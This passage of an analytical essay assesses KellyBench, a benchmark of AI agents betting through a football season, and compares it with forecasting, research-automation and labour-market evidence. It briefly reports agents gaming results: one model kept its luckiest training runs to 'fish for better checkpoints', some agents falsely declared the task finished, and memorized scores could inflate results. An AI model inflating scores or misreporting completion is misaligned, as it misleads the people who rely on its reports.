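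The answer also differs between models. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 made forecasts slightly worse than the odds, which is enough to explain their modest losses. They failed mainly at predicting football, and they also kept betting when they had no edge. Kimi K2.5 is the clearest example of an agent that could not manage a long task, but its forecasts were also the worst of the five, so it would probably have lost money even with working tools.

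## Is "static versus dynamic" the right way to divide what AI can and cannot do?

Tests of AI agents usually have fixed rules and a clear finish. Grady and colleagues give an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The agent has to write a program for a statistical sampling method, following a 1992 paper. It never has to form its own theory of how something works, act on it, and revise it when the results contradict it.

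Many jobs require adapting to change and acting on predictions. A chess knight moves the same way in every game, as Grady and colleagues point out, but a share may behave differently after a change in the market, and an athlete may never fully recover from a serious injury. An agent that manages money therefore has to notice when its old data is no longer reliable. It also has to act sensibly on its predictions, because a forecaster who is more accurate than the public on average can still go bankrupt by staking too much on a few bad estimates. If developers train models mostly on fixed tasks, the models may have a weakness here that the usual tests would miss.

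KellyBench suits this argument better than most forecasting tests. Those tend to consist of one-off questions about unrelated events, so the answer to one is little help with the next. A football season has hundreds of similar matches, which give an agent repeated chances to find and correct its mistakes.

General Reasoning has a commercial interest in this argument, which is a good reason to check its explanation of the losses but not to reject it, since anyone can examine the tests and the reasoning. University researchers Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) made a similar complaint in *LLM-SoccerArena*, writing that most forecasting benchmarks are static and use events whose outcomes are already known.

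There is a good case, then, for testing agents in changing conditions. Whether changing conditions caused the losses in KellyBench is a separate question.

### Five differences at once

The Terminal-Bench task and KellyBench differ in at least five ways.

| Property | Writing the sampling program | KellyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One program | 120 matchdays, 500 to 1,000 tool calls |
| Changing patterns | The method stays the same | Teams, scoring rates and home advantage change |
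| Openness | The instructions name the method | The agent chooses its own method |
| Chance | A correct program should pass almost every time | A good bet often loses |
| Competition | No opponent | The agent has to beat the odds by more than the bookmaker's margin |

The static-versus-dynamic framing attributes the losses to length and changing patterns. But an agent could do well at the first task and badly at the second because of any of these differences, and comparing the two tasks can't show which one matters most.

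KellyBench, which Grady and colleagues describe as open-ended, leaves only the method open. The agent's goal, to maximise the logarithm of its bankroll, is as exact as that of any programming test. One of their experiments nearly isolates the effect of leaving the method open. Claude Opus 4.6 almost broke even when it was given the experts' rubric, which in effect specified which methods to use, although the season was just as long and changeable as before. If the improvement was more than luck, choosing a method was a large part of the difficulty.

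Chance makes it hard to learn from results, even when nothing changes. Suppose an agent finds bets at odds of 1.90 that earn an average of 5p per pound staked. Its expected profit would reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 1,400 bets, or twelve seasons at GPT-5.4's average of 115 bets per run. An agent that judges its strategy by its bankroll is therefore mostly reacting to luck. It can learn faster by comparing its probabilities with the odds on every match.

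Some of what Grady and colleagues count as change is missing data. They cite the three newly promoted clubs as an example of non-stationarity, because the agents had few or no recent top-division matches for them. But clubs come up from the second division every year, and the agents' records, which went back to 1993–94, included more than 80 earlier cases, enough to estimate how promoted clubs usually perform. The arrival of weak new teams is one of the most stable patterns in English football, and most agents failed to use it.

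### The missing controls

To find out which property causes the losses, General Reasoning would have to change one and keep the others the same.

A test of the effect of changing patterns could simulate two leagues. In one, teams would keep the same strength all season. In the other, they would gradually improve or decline. The bookmaker's odds would be equally accurate in both. If agents lost as much in the stable league, changing patterns could not explain the losses. Because the teams would be invented, agents also could not rely on remembered results.

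Researchers could measure the effect of session length by having a new agent take over in March with the same data and a full bankroll, then comparing its forecasts with those that an agent working since August made for the same matches. If the new agent did better, the long session probably made the other agent's forecasts worse. The difference might be large for Kimi K2.5, which began to garble its commands late in one run, and there might be none for GPT-5.4.

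A weaker market is harder to design. Besides removing the bookmaker's margin, the designer would have to add deliberate errors to the odds that an agent could discover from past matches, such as a slight overestimate of home advantage. Without those errors, every bet would have an expected profit of zero, so a skilled agent and a careless one would both break even on average. Because the designer would know the size of the errors, they could work out how much profit the agent had missed.

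General Reasoning could begin with the three older seasons it already offers for training. At about $2,000 per run, five runs of GPT-5.4 on each season would cost around $30,000. These runs would show whether the losses were specific to 2023–24, but they would not isolate a single cause, because the seasons differ in their odds and available data. An agent starting in August 2000, for example, would have no player records.

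Another check could use the existing runs. Grady and colleagues suggest that the market's advantage grew during the season because many agents never retrained their forecasting models. If so, the gap between the agents' log loss and the market's should be wider in May than in August, but the main results give only one gap per model for the whole season. At least some of the poor forecasting was there from the start, since the Opus 4.6 agent gave Burnley a 40% chance against Manchester City on the opening day.

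If models do badly because developers train them in static environments, a model trained on the three older seasons should do better on the 2023–24 season. The paper does not report testing this.

### How dynamic is KellyBench?

Every run of KellyBench replays the same 380 matches in the same order and at the same odds. The agent's bets don't move the odds, and no bookmaker limits its account for winning too often. Bill Benter, by contrast, had to restrict his stakes on Hong Kong horse races because his own bets affected the prices. Similarly, when a company cuts its prices, its rivals may respond.

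So KellyBench can test whether an agent notices change, but not whether it can cope with the effects of its own decisions. It also has a weakness that Grady and colleagues criticise in other tests, because the 2023–24 season is a fixed task that a developer could tune an agent to.

Even without the internet, an agent could draw on memorized individual scores or general facts about the season, possibly including how it ended. Only the instruction to follow a rules-based strategy guards against this.

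The GPT-5.4 agent that recalled City's 3–0 win at Burnley also noted that the score "suggests a potential bet on away and over", meaning a City win and more than 2.5 goals. At KellyBench's odds, staking the whole £220 bankroll on more than 2.5 goals would have raised it to £367 on the first day.

Memory of general facts would be harder to detect. For example, the season had unusually many goals and few draws. Forecasters often adjust their models to predict more draws, and an agent that remembered the season could skip this adjustment and give a plausible statistical reason for doing so. Grady and colleagues doubt that any agent did this, because the agents lost money and their strategies were crude. They also expect that an agent exploiting remembered scores would keep changing its rules to suit the next match, and they saw no sign of this.

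Their reasoning is convincing for the headline result but less so for future scores. If a new model makes a profit, readers will need to know whether it predicted the match results or had memorized them. Grady and colleagues advise anyone running the test to check the transcripts.

The instruction not to bet on intuition may also have made the agents bet worse, by discouraging them from using what any football fan knew about City and Burnley. To that extent, KellyBench measures how well an agent can build a statistical model from data files, which is a narrower skill than coping with a changing world.

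### How static is programming?

The agents in KellyBench spent much of their time programming, and several of their worst mistakes were ordinary programming errors, such as a backtest that had access to the answers. Benzinga's headline, "AI Can Code, But It Can't Bet", is misleading because the agents lost money partly through bad code.

Programming tests are usually static because their designers freeze the project and define in advance what counts as correct. Real programming is dynamic because colleagues edit the same files, outside libraries release new versions, and customers change their minds about what they want. High scores on these tests may therefore exaggerate how well agents cope with real projects.

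Programming tasks can also be long. The research group METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates each model's time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. So Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that lost money at betting, could often finish software tasks that would take a person more than a working day.

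This weakens the idea that agents fail whenever a task is long, but it doesn't rule out length as a cause of failure in KellyBench. The two people who attempted the betting task had a week each. If that means about 40 hours of work, the task is more than three times as long as Opus 4.6's horizon, and we would expect the model to fail more than half the time even if football never changed. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks end in a clear success or failure and a betting season doesn't. The horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) wrote that it did not consider any of its numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

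### Forecasting matches before they happened

The 2026 World Cup let researchers test models on football without the risk that the models already knew the results. The matches had uncertainty, fresh news and competitive odds, but the models didn't have to spend a season building and maintaining software. If a changing world were the main obstacle, the models should have done badly.

The best AI systems in these tests forecast about as well as the betting market. Schröder and colleagues collected 8,736 forecasts from seven models, covering all 104 matches. Each model made predictions with and without web search, at three times before each match. Gemini 3.1 Pro, searching the web about two hours before kick-off, had a Brier score of 0.497, compared with 0.498 for the closing odds (lower is better). The best system in Wang and colleagues' test narrowly beat the bookmaker BetVictor and picked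 more correct results than the prediction market Polymarket (70.7% against 65.4%). These leads are too small to show that AI can beat the market, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI generally cannot forecast in changing conditions.

Gemini is the most informative case because the same model lost an average of 66% in KellyBench. It was the best of seven models in Schröder and colleagues' test, so its score there may slightly overstate its ability. Even so, it could estimate the chances in a football match when asked directly. In KellyBench it had to design statistical software to estimate those chances, then decide how much to bet.

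Ding and colleagues' World Cup betting test suggests how much staking rules matter. Gemini made a profit of 3.7% on the money it staked, although it had the worst Brier score of the four models. It bet on 103 of the 104 matches, staking an average of $84. The limit was $100 per match regardless of earlier results, so a loss could never stop it from betting on the next match. In KellyBench, an agent that staked 84% of its bankroll and lost would have only 16% left. The World Cup test kept the changing world and the competitive market but removed the risk of ruin, and Gemini's large bets did little harm.

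One objection is that the models may have just copied the odds. In Ding and colleagues' test, each model's probability that the first-named team would win correlated with the market's at between 0.97 and 0.99. All four models picked the same result in 92% of the matches. Using the odds is a sensible way to forecast, and agents in KellyBench could do it too, but it doesn't show that a model can work out for itself how the world has changed.

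Schröder and colleagues' forecasts without web search help answer this objection, because the models could not look up the odds. Giving every result a one-third chance produces a Brier score of 0.667. A day before kick-off, the models averaged 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it, so about 85% of their improvement over equal chances came from general knowledge learned in training. Later news added even less, improving the average score with search by only 0.002 between a day and two hours before kick-off.

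Up-to-date information mattered less for forecasting accuracy than the "static versus dynamic" framing implies. It could still matter for betting, because a forecaster with slightly old information may be nearly as accurate as the market and still lose money when the two disagree. National teams at a World Cup may also be easier to judge from old knowledge than clubs that buy and sell players every summer.

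The scores from the two studies are not directly comparable, so each model is best compared with the odds in its own study. Ding and colleagues calculated a Brier score of 0.469 for the betting market in the same tournament, well below Schröder and colleagues' 0.498. Ding and colleagues used different odds, mostly opening prices for the knockout matches, and may have recorded some results differently.

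Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could update their forecasts during a match. Three models received the current score and events about every seven minutes. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the final result 55.4% of the time just before the score changed and 77.4% just after. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 66.9% to 78.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 64.6% to 78.5%. A goal makes any match easier to predict, so a person who always picked the leading team would improve too. But the models did at least use the new information they were given. In KellyBench, an agent had to decide for itself that new results were worth studying and then rewrite its software to account for them.

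### Failure when nothing changes

The framing also implies that agents should do well when the problem stays the same. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents did badly on such a problem. Epoch asked two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training on text. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced the technique.

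The starting point, the measures of success and the human result to match were all fixed. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement after Epoch allowed for its slower training, and its method seems to have come from earlier work. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Newer models whose training data probably included the paper also failed to match its original result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. As in KellyBench, remembered answers make the scores harder to interpret. These models had the idea and still fell short, so a lack of new ideas was not the only problem.

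This is a single, difficult research problem, so it can't show how often agents fail at fixed tasks. But it is enough to show that strong agents can fail at a long, open-ended task even when the world around them doesn't change.

Agents have done much better at research with quick and reliable feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or predicting human preferences. The model proposes an experiment, and a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. The model then reads the results and proposes another experiment, continuing until it has used 40 hours on one processor or 120 hours have passed.

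Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They estimated that Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing time to get equally good results. Runs cost an average of $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

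Grady and colleagues define intelligence partly as the ability to learn from experience, and the agents in TasteVal did this over many rounds of experiments. The result partly fits the static-versus-dynamic framing, because the tasks were fixed and had clear scores. But it doesn't fit the broader suggestion that agents can only follow known procedures and can't revise their approach based on results.

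In a smaller experiment in the same study, Jaffe and Sherburn kept the research problems the same but hid the scoring method for four of the tasks, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had also worked with the scores visible, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with people facing the same difficulty. Still, KellyBench lacks this kind of controlled comparison, and the results suggest that unclear feedback alone can roughly halve an agent's efficiency.

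KellyBench would also benefit from separating planning from programming, as TasteVal does. General Reasoning could give every agent the same reliable software for placing bets and calculating stakes, and ask the agent only for probabilities. The remaining losses would then come from forecasting. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 was about as efficient when it wrote its own code as when another agent wrote it, which suggests that dividing the work this way need not distort the results.

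### Would another dividing line work better?

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* divides tasks by how easily success can be verified, and describes recent tests in which agents made progress on tasks where verification is easy. KellyBench fits this distinction even though its software calculates every agent's balance exactly. An agent can't judge a particular decision by its balance, because sensible bets often lose and foolish ones sometimes win. In TasteVal, by contrast, scoring a result typically took less than ten minutes and involved little random variation.

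How noisy the feedback is may therefore matter more than whether the world changes. Models handled noisy results badly in both studies of AI research. In TasteVal, the best human experts measured how much their results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. In Epoch's test, both models reran almost identical training and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so at least part of the problem was that it was willing to inflate its score. Agents in KellyBench made a similar mistake when they relied on whichever betting strategy had done best on past matches.

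AI agents show the same weakness to different degrees on long research projects with a fixed goal. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents work for days on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, and the company found that the agents differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

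The evidence that a lack of new ideas limits what AI can do is weaker than it first appears. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, and 92% of them used or combined existing methods without major changes. Most research progress made within a few days probably comes from choosing and combining known methods well, which is also how the human quant approached KellyBench.

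Noise can't explain everything, because football forecasts are noisy too, and the World Cup models were about as accurate as the odds. Those models already had a great deal of information about football and could look up the rest, so they didn't have to learn it from a few months of results. Agents seem to have the most trouble when they have to discover something new from noisy evidence and can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. Beating the Premier League odds is an extreme example, since any pattern that is easy to find is probably already reflected in them. A changing world makes this harder, because old evidence becomes less useful before enough new evidence arrives, but an agent can face the same difficulty in a world that stays the same.

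## Do the results deflate the hype about autonomous agents?

The losses are a good reason for an investor not to let an agent bet unsupervised. They are weaker evidence that agents are unreliable on long tasks in general, and almost no evidence against a company's claim that AI has replaced staff. The coverage did not keep these conclusions separate. Ars Technica opened by suggesting that even the most advanced systems struggle to analyse the real world over long periods, and Benzinga's article moved from football bets to layoffs within a few paragraphs.

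Each conclusion needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What KellyBench supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should yet leave an agent alone with money in a market | Repeated trials of current agents in several markets, compared with simple strategies | 25 runs of one simulated betting season, including six bankruptcies |
| Agents are unreliable on long tasks in general | Many kinds of long task, each with a short version for comparison | One long task and no short version |
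| Companies exaggerate how far AI replaces staff | Records of the work AI took over, its quality, and changes in employment | Nothing about any company |

For anyone considering letting an agent manage money unsupervised, the six bankruptcies matter more than the average losses, because an owner can tolerate a fund that slightly trails the market more easily than one that might lose everything. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never went bankrupt in their ten combined runs. But an agent with a 26% chance of bankruptcy each season would still survive ten independent seasons about 5% of the time, so ten runs are too few to show that even these two were safe.

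### From football bets to job cuts

Benzinga correctly said that every model lost money on average. To connect this to layoffs, it had to assume that beating a betting market is a fair test of office work, and that companies cut jobs because they expected AI to do that work alone.

Most jobs don't require anyone to beat an efficient market. A bettor has to beat everyone else's combined judgement, while a clerk who processes invoices only has to get each one right, however good other clerks are. Most competent office workers would probably lose money betting too, as General Reasoning's AI researcher did, and no employer would think they were bad at their jobs because of it. Betting is a fairer comparison for the work of fund managers and traders, but they are a small part of the workforce.

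Office workers also usually get some instruction in how to do their jobs. When Opus 4.6 had the experts' rubric, it came close to breaking even, and Grady and colleagues suggest that a better prompt or a guided planning stage might improve results. A company that writes down its procedures gives an agent similar help.

AI can also displace work without doing a whole job. Suppose ten people answer customers' questions, and software that drafts replies saves each of them a tenth of their time. Nine people could then answer the same number of questions, even if the software never sent a reply by itself. The employer might cut a job, leave a vacancy unfilled or answer more questions. That choice doesn't depend on whether the software could run the department alone for a season.

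A company's stated reason for a layoff is weak evidence of what AI can do. Managers may credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because efficiency sounds better to investors than falling sales. They may also cut staff to pay for AI that hasn't proved itself yet. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. The timing of a layoff can therefore mislead, since a machine might have been able to do the job for years before the employer cut it.

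Benzinga may still be right that companies exaggerate, but the evidence would have to come from whether they quietly rehire, what happens to the quality of their work, and which tasks their software actually does.

### What happens in the Citrini scenario?

Benzinga also argued that the Citrini scenario requires AI to make financial decisions on its own, so agents that fail at betting make it less likely to happen soon. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which set out the scenario, contains no such requirement. Published on 22 February, it describes itself as "a scenario, not a prediction" and is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak.

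The crisis develops as follows:

1. Coding agents make business software cheap to copy. Customers build their own or threaten to, and one of them gets a 30% discount from its supplier.
2. Software companies lose revenue, cut staff and spend the savings on more AI. Their customers cut staff too, and cancel the software licences those workers used.
3. Shopping agents compare prices before every purchase, look for cheaper insurance each year and avoid card fees. Companies that depended on customers' inertia lose much of their income.
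4. White-collar workers lose their jobs or take lower-paid ones, and spend less. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3% to 4%.
5. Software companies default on loans that assumed steady subscriptions. The losses spread to life insurers, and lenders begin to doubt whether well-paid borrowers can repay their mortgages.

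In the scenario, companies that lose sales replace more staff with AI, which starts the cycle again. Citrini Research gives the example of a company that spends $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, then cuts the first to $70 million and raises the second to $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples while its total spending falls from $105 million to $90 million. Companies therefore keep buying AI in a slump, when they might stop building factories.

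None of these steps requires an agent to beat a market. The agents' financial decisions mostly involve finding a cheaper insurer or a cheaper way to pay, which they can do by comparing listed prices. An agent that loses money betting on Burnley could still be very good at finding a cheap flight. The human lenders and investors are the ones who misjudge the market.

The scenario does depend on agents that work without supervision. In it, they run in the background for shoppers, resolve customers' complaints and, by 2028, complete research projects that take many weeks. Agents that garble their commands or stop early would slow this work down, so those failures in KellyBench are more relevant to the scenario than the lost bets. But shopping and customer service consist mainly of short, separate tasks, and an agent that loses track after several hundred steps could start each one afresh.

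There are better reasons to doubt the scenario. A shopper who saves money on insurance can spend it elsewhere, and Citrini Research gives little weight to that spending. Fortune (2026) reported that Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal based on current economic data. Investors took the essay seriously, though, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it had partly caused that week's fall in the market.

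### Why an employer might still worry

Benzinga would have had a better argument if it had looked at how the agents worked rather than at the money. In eight of the 25 runs, the agent declared the season finished with matches still to play. An agent that stopped early like this while running a payroll would leave people unpaid. One that found a fault in its own work and carried on without fixing it, as GLM-5 did with its forecasts of draws, could repeat the mistake for months. These would be serious problems in almost any job an agent did unsupervised.

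A short trial could easily miss these false finishes. If the chance of one were the same on every matchday, a rate of about 1 in 310 would be enough to affect eight runs out of 25 over a full season. An employer who tried the agent for ten matchdays would then see the fault only about 3% of the time. The real mistakes were less evenly spread, since one Kimi K2.5 run wrote six final summaries. A stronger model may therefore have a much lower rate, but faults that appear only late in a long session would be even harder to catch.

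The results are a good reason to supervise agents, but weaker evidence that agents can't replace workers. A simple program could check the fixture list and reject an agent's false claim that the season was over. GLM-5 described several of its faults correctly, so a manager who read its notes could have told it to fix them.

Supervising an agent can also take much less time than doing the work. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking an agent's version takes ten minutes, and one version in ten is so bad that the person has to do the task from scratch. Even with these failures, the person spends an average of 16 minutes per task, a saving of 73%. The saving depends on the checker noticing every failure. It disappears when checking takes almost as long as doing the work, as with a football forecast whose quality may not be clear for several seasons.

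### How much have agents improved since April?

Developers have since replaced the models that General Reasoning tested, and the best evidence on how quickly models are improving comes from one company, Anthropic, which develops Claude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work there, including about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

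At that pace, the seven months between the KellyBench headlines and METR's assessment would produce about as much progress as fourteen months did before. But the estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable methods put the pace between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. Including models from all developers gives 1.4 times, which would make the seven months equivalent to about ten at the earlier rate. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

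Faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't show that agents can work alone. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complicated work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

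Two weeks later, METR published broader measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated its time-horizon estimates. The updated test set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

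In the original version, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. If that trend continued, the horizon would have grown from 12 hours in April, the estimate for Opus 4.6, to about 40 hours by November, roughly the working week that General Reasoning gave its two human bettors. But a model fails about half the tasks at its horizon, and few employers would leave a worker with that failure rate unsupervised.

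The newer tests also included work that depends on judgement, and the models did badly at it. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Epoch AI's research experiment, two models kept their luckiest results, which also suggests poor judgement.

The claim that agents fail at long tasks in general has therefore lost support since April, at least for tasks whose results software can check. The evidence has become stronger for a narrower claim, that agents are unreliable when success depends on judgement and nobody can check it quickly. KellyBench fits this narrower claim, but its results are now old, and the only newer scores are for two Chinese models, which still lost money.

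### Agents in a trading game

A game run by an investment firm suggests that newer agents may still take too much risk with money. Elm Wealth (2026) had four AI models play ten rounds of its Crystal Ball Game, starting with $1 million in play money. Players bet on stocks and bonds after seeing the day's headlines but not what the markets did. The headlines give them useful information that ordinary investors lack before trading.

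Claude finished with an average of about $2.6 million and was right on 60.7% of its bets. ChatGPT came second, Grok roughly broke even and Gemini lost a considerable amount. So at least one model could turn useful information into a profit, whereas no model made a profit on average in KellyBench.

The size of the bets was the problem. Claude's average stock position was 10.8 times its wealth, so a move of about 9.3% against it would have wiped out its account. The US stock market has moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000, according to an analysis of the game carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The analysts judged that all four models bet too much. They had told the models that the money was all their financial wealth except a pension that covered basic needs, and thought a capable model should have inferred that it should be careful.

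Claude's record allows a rough check against the Kelly criterion. For small, frequent bets, the best multiple of a player's current stakes is approximately the average return divided by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Claude's returns averaged 10.48% a day with a standard deviation of 33.3%, so

best multiple = 0.1048 / 0.333² ≈ 0.95

Claude was therefore betting slightly more than full Kelly. That would suit a player who knew its accuracy in advance and cared only about long-term growth. Claude could not have known its accuracy, so fractional Kelly would have been safer.

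This adds only a little support to the claim that nobody should let an agent trade in a market unsupervised, because the game and KellyBench are both simulations. In a real market, an agent would pay trading costs, its large orders would move prices, and a broker would probably refuse to lend it ten times its wealth. A firm could also limit position sizes, which would reduce much of the danger even if the agent didn't improve.

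### What happened to jobs?

The large wave of AI layoffs that some people expected in 2026 did not come. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs considers the wave delayed and expects companies to keep hiring and firing few people for another year. Citrini Research's scenario has the first wave beginning in early 2026, so that wave is already late, though the scenario's crisis doesn't start until 2027.

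Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, puts the October figure at only about 1,200. Benzinga's numbers for the first quarter of 2026, almost half of nearly 80,000 layoffs, imply around 13,000 a month in the technology industry alone. The two counts differ greatly, though they may use different methods.

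AI's capabilities can't easily explain this fall, because models improved quickly over the same months. Companies probably changed how they explained their layoffs. The count includes only publicly announced cuts that the company attributed at least partly to AI, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), and companies have recently cited market and economic conditions more often. The count could therefore miss jobs that AI replaced and include others that it didn't.

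It also misses jobs that companies never fill. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

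Claims that AI is already replacing workers across the whole economy therefore look exaggerated, as Benzinga suspected, but there is now more support for the claim that it has reduced the need for junior staff in some occupations. KellyBench contributed to neither finding, and its results would have been a poor guide to both. Five months before KellyBench, the November 2025 version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper had already found a 16% relative decline in employment for young workers, concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them.

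AI may not be the only cause of the decline in hiring of young workers. SIEPR, a Stanford economic research institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year, so if hiring began to weaken before then, something else must have started the decline. Evidence that AI makes workers more productive is also mixed. Wilkins cites a study by the analytics company ActivTrak in which people who used AI on the job worked 90 minutes more a day than those who didn't, but people with heavy workloads may be more likely to use it.
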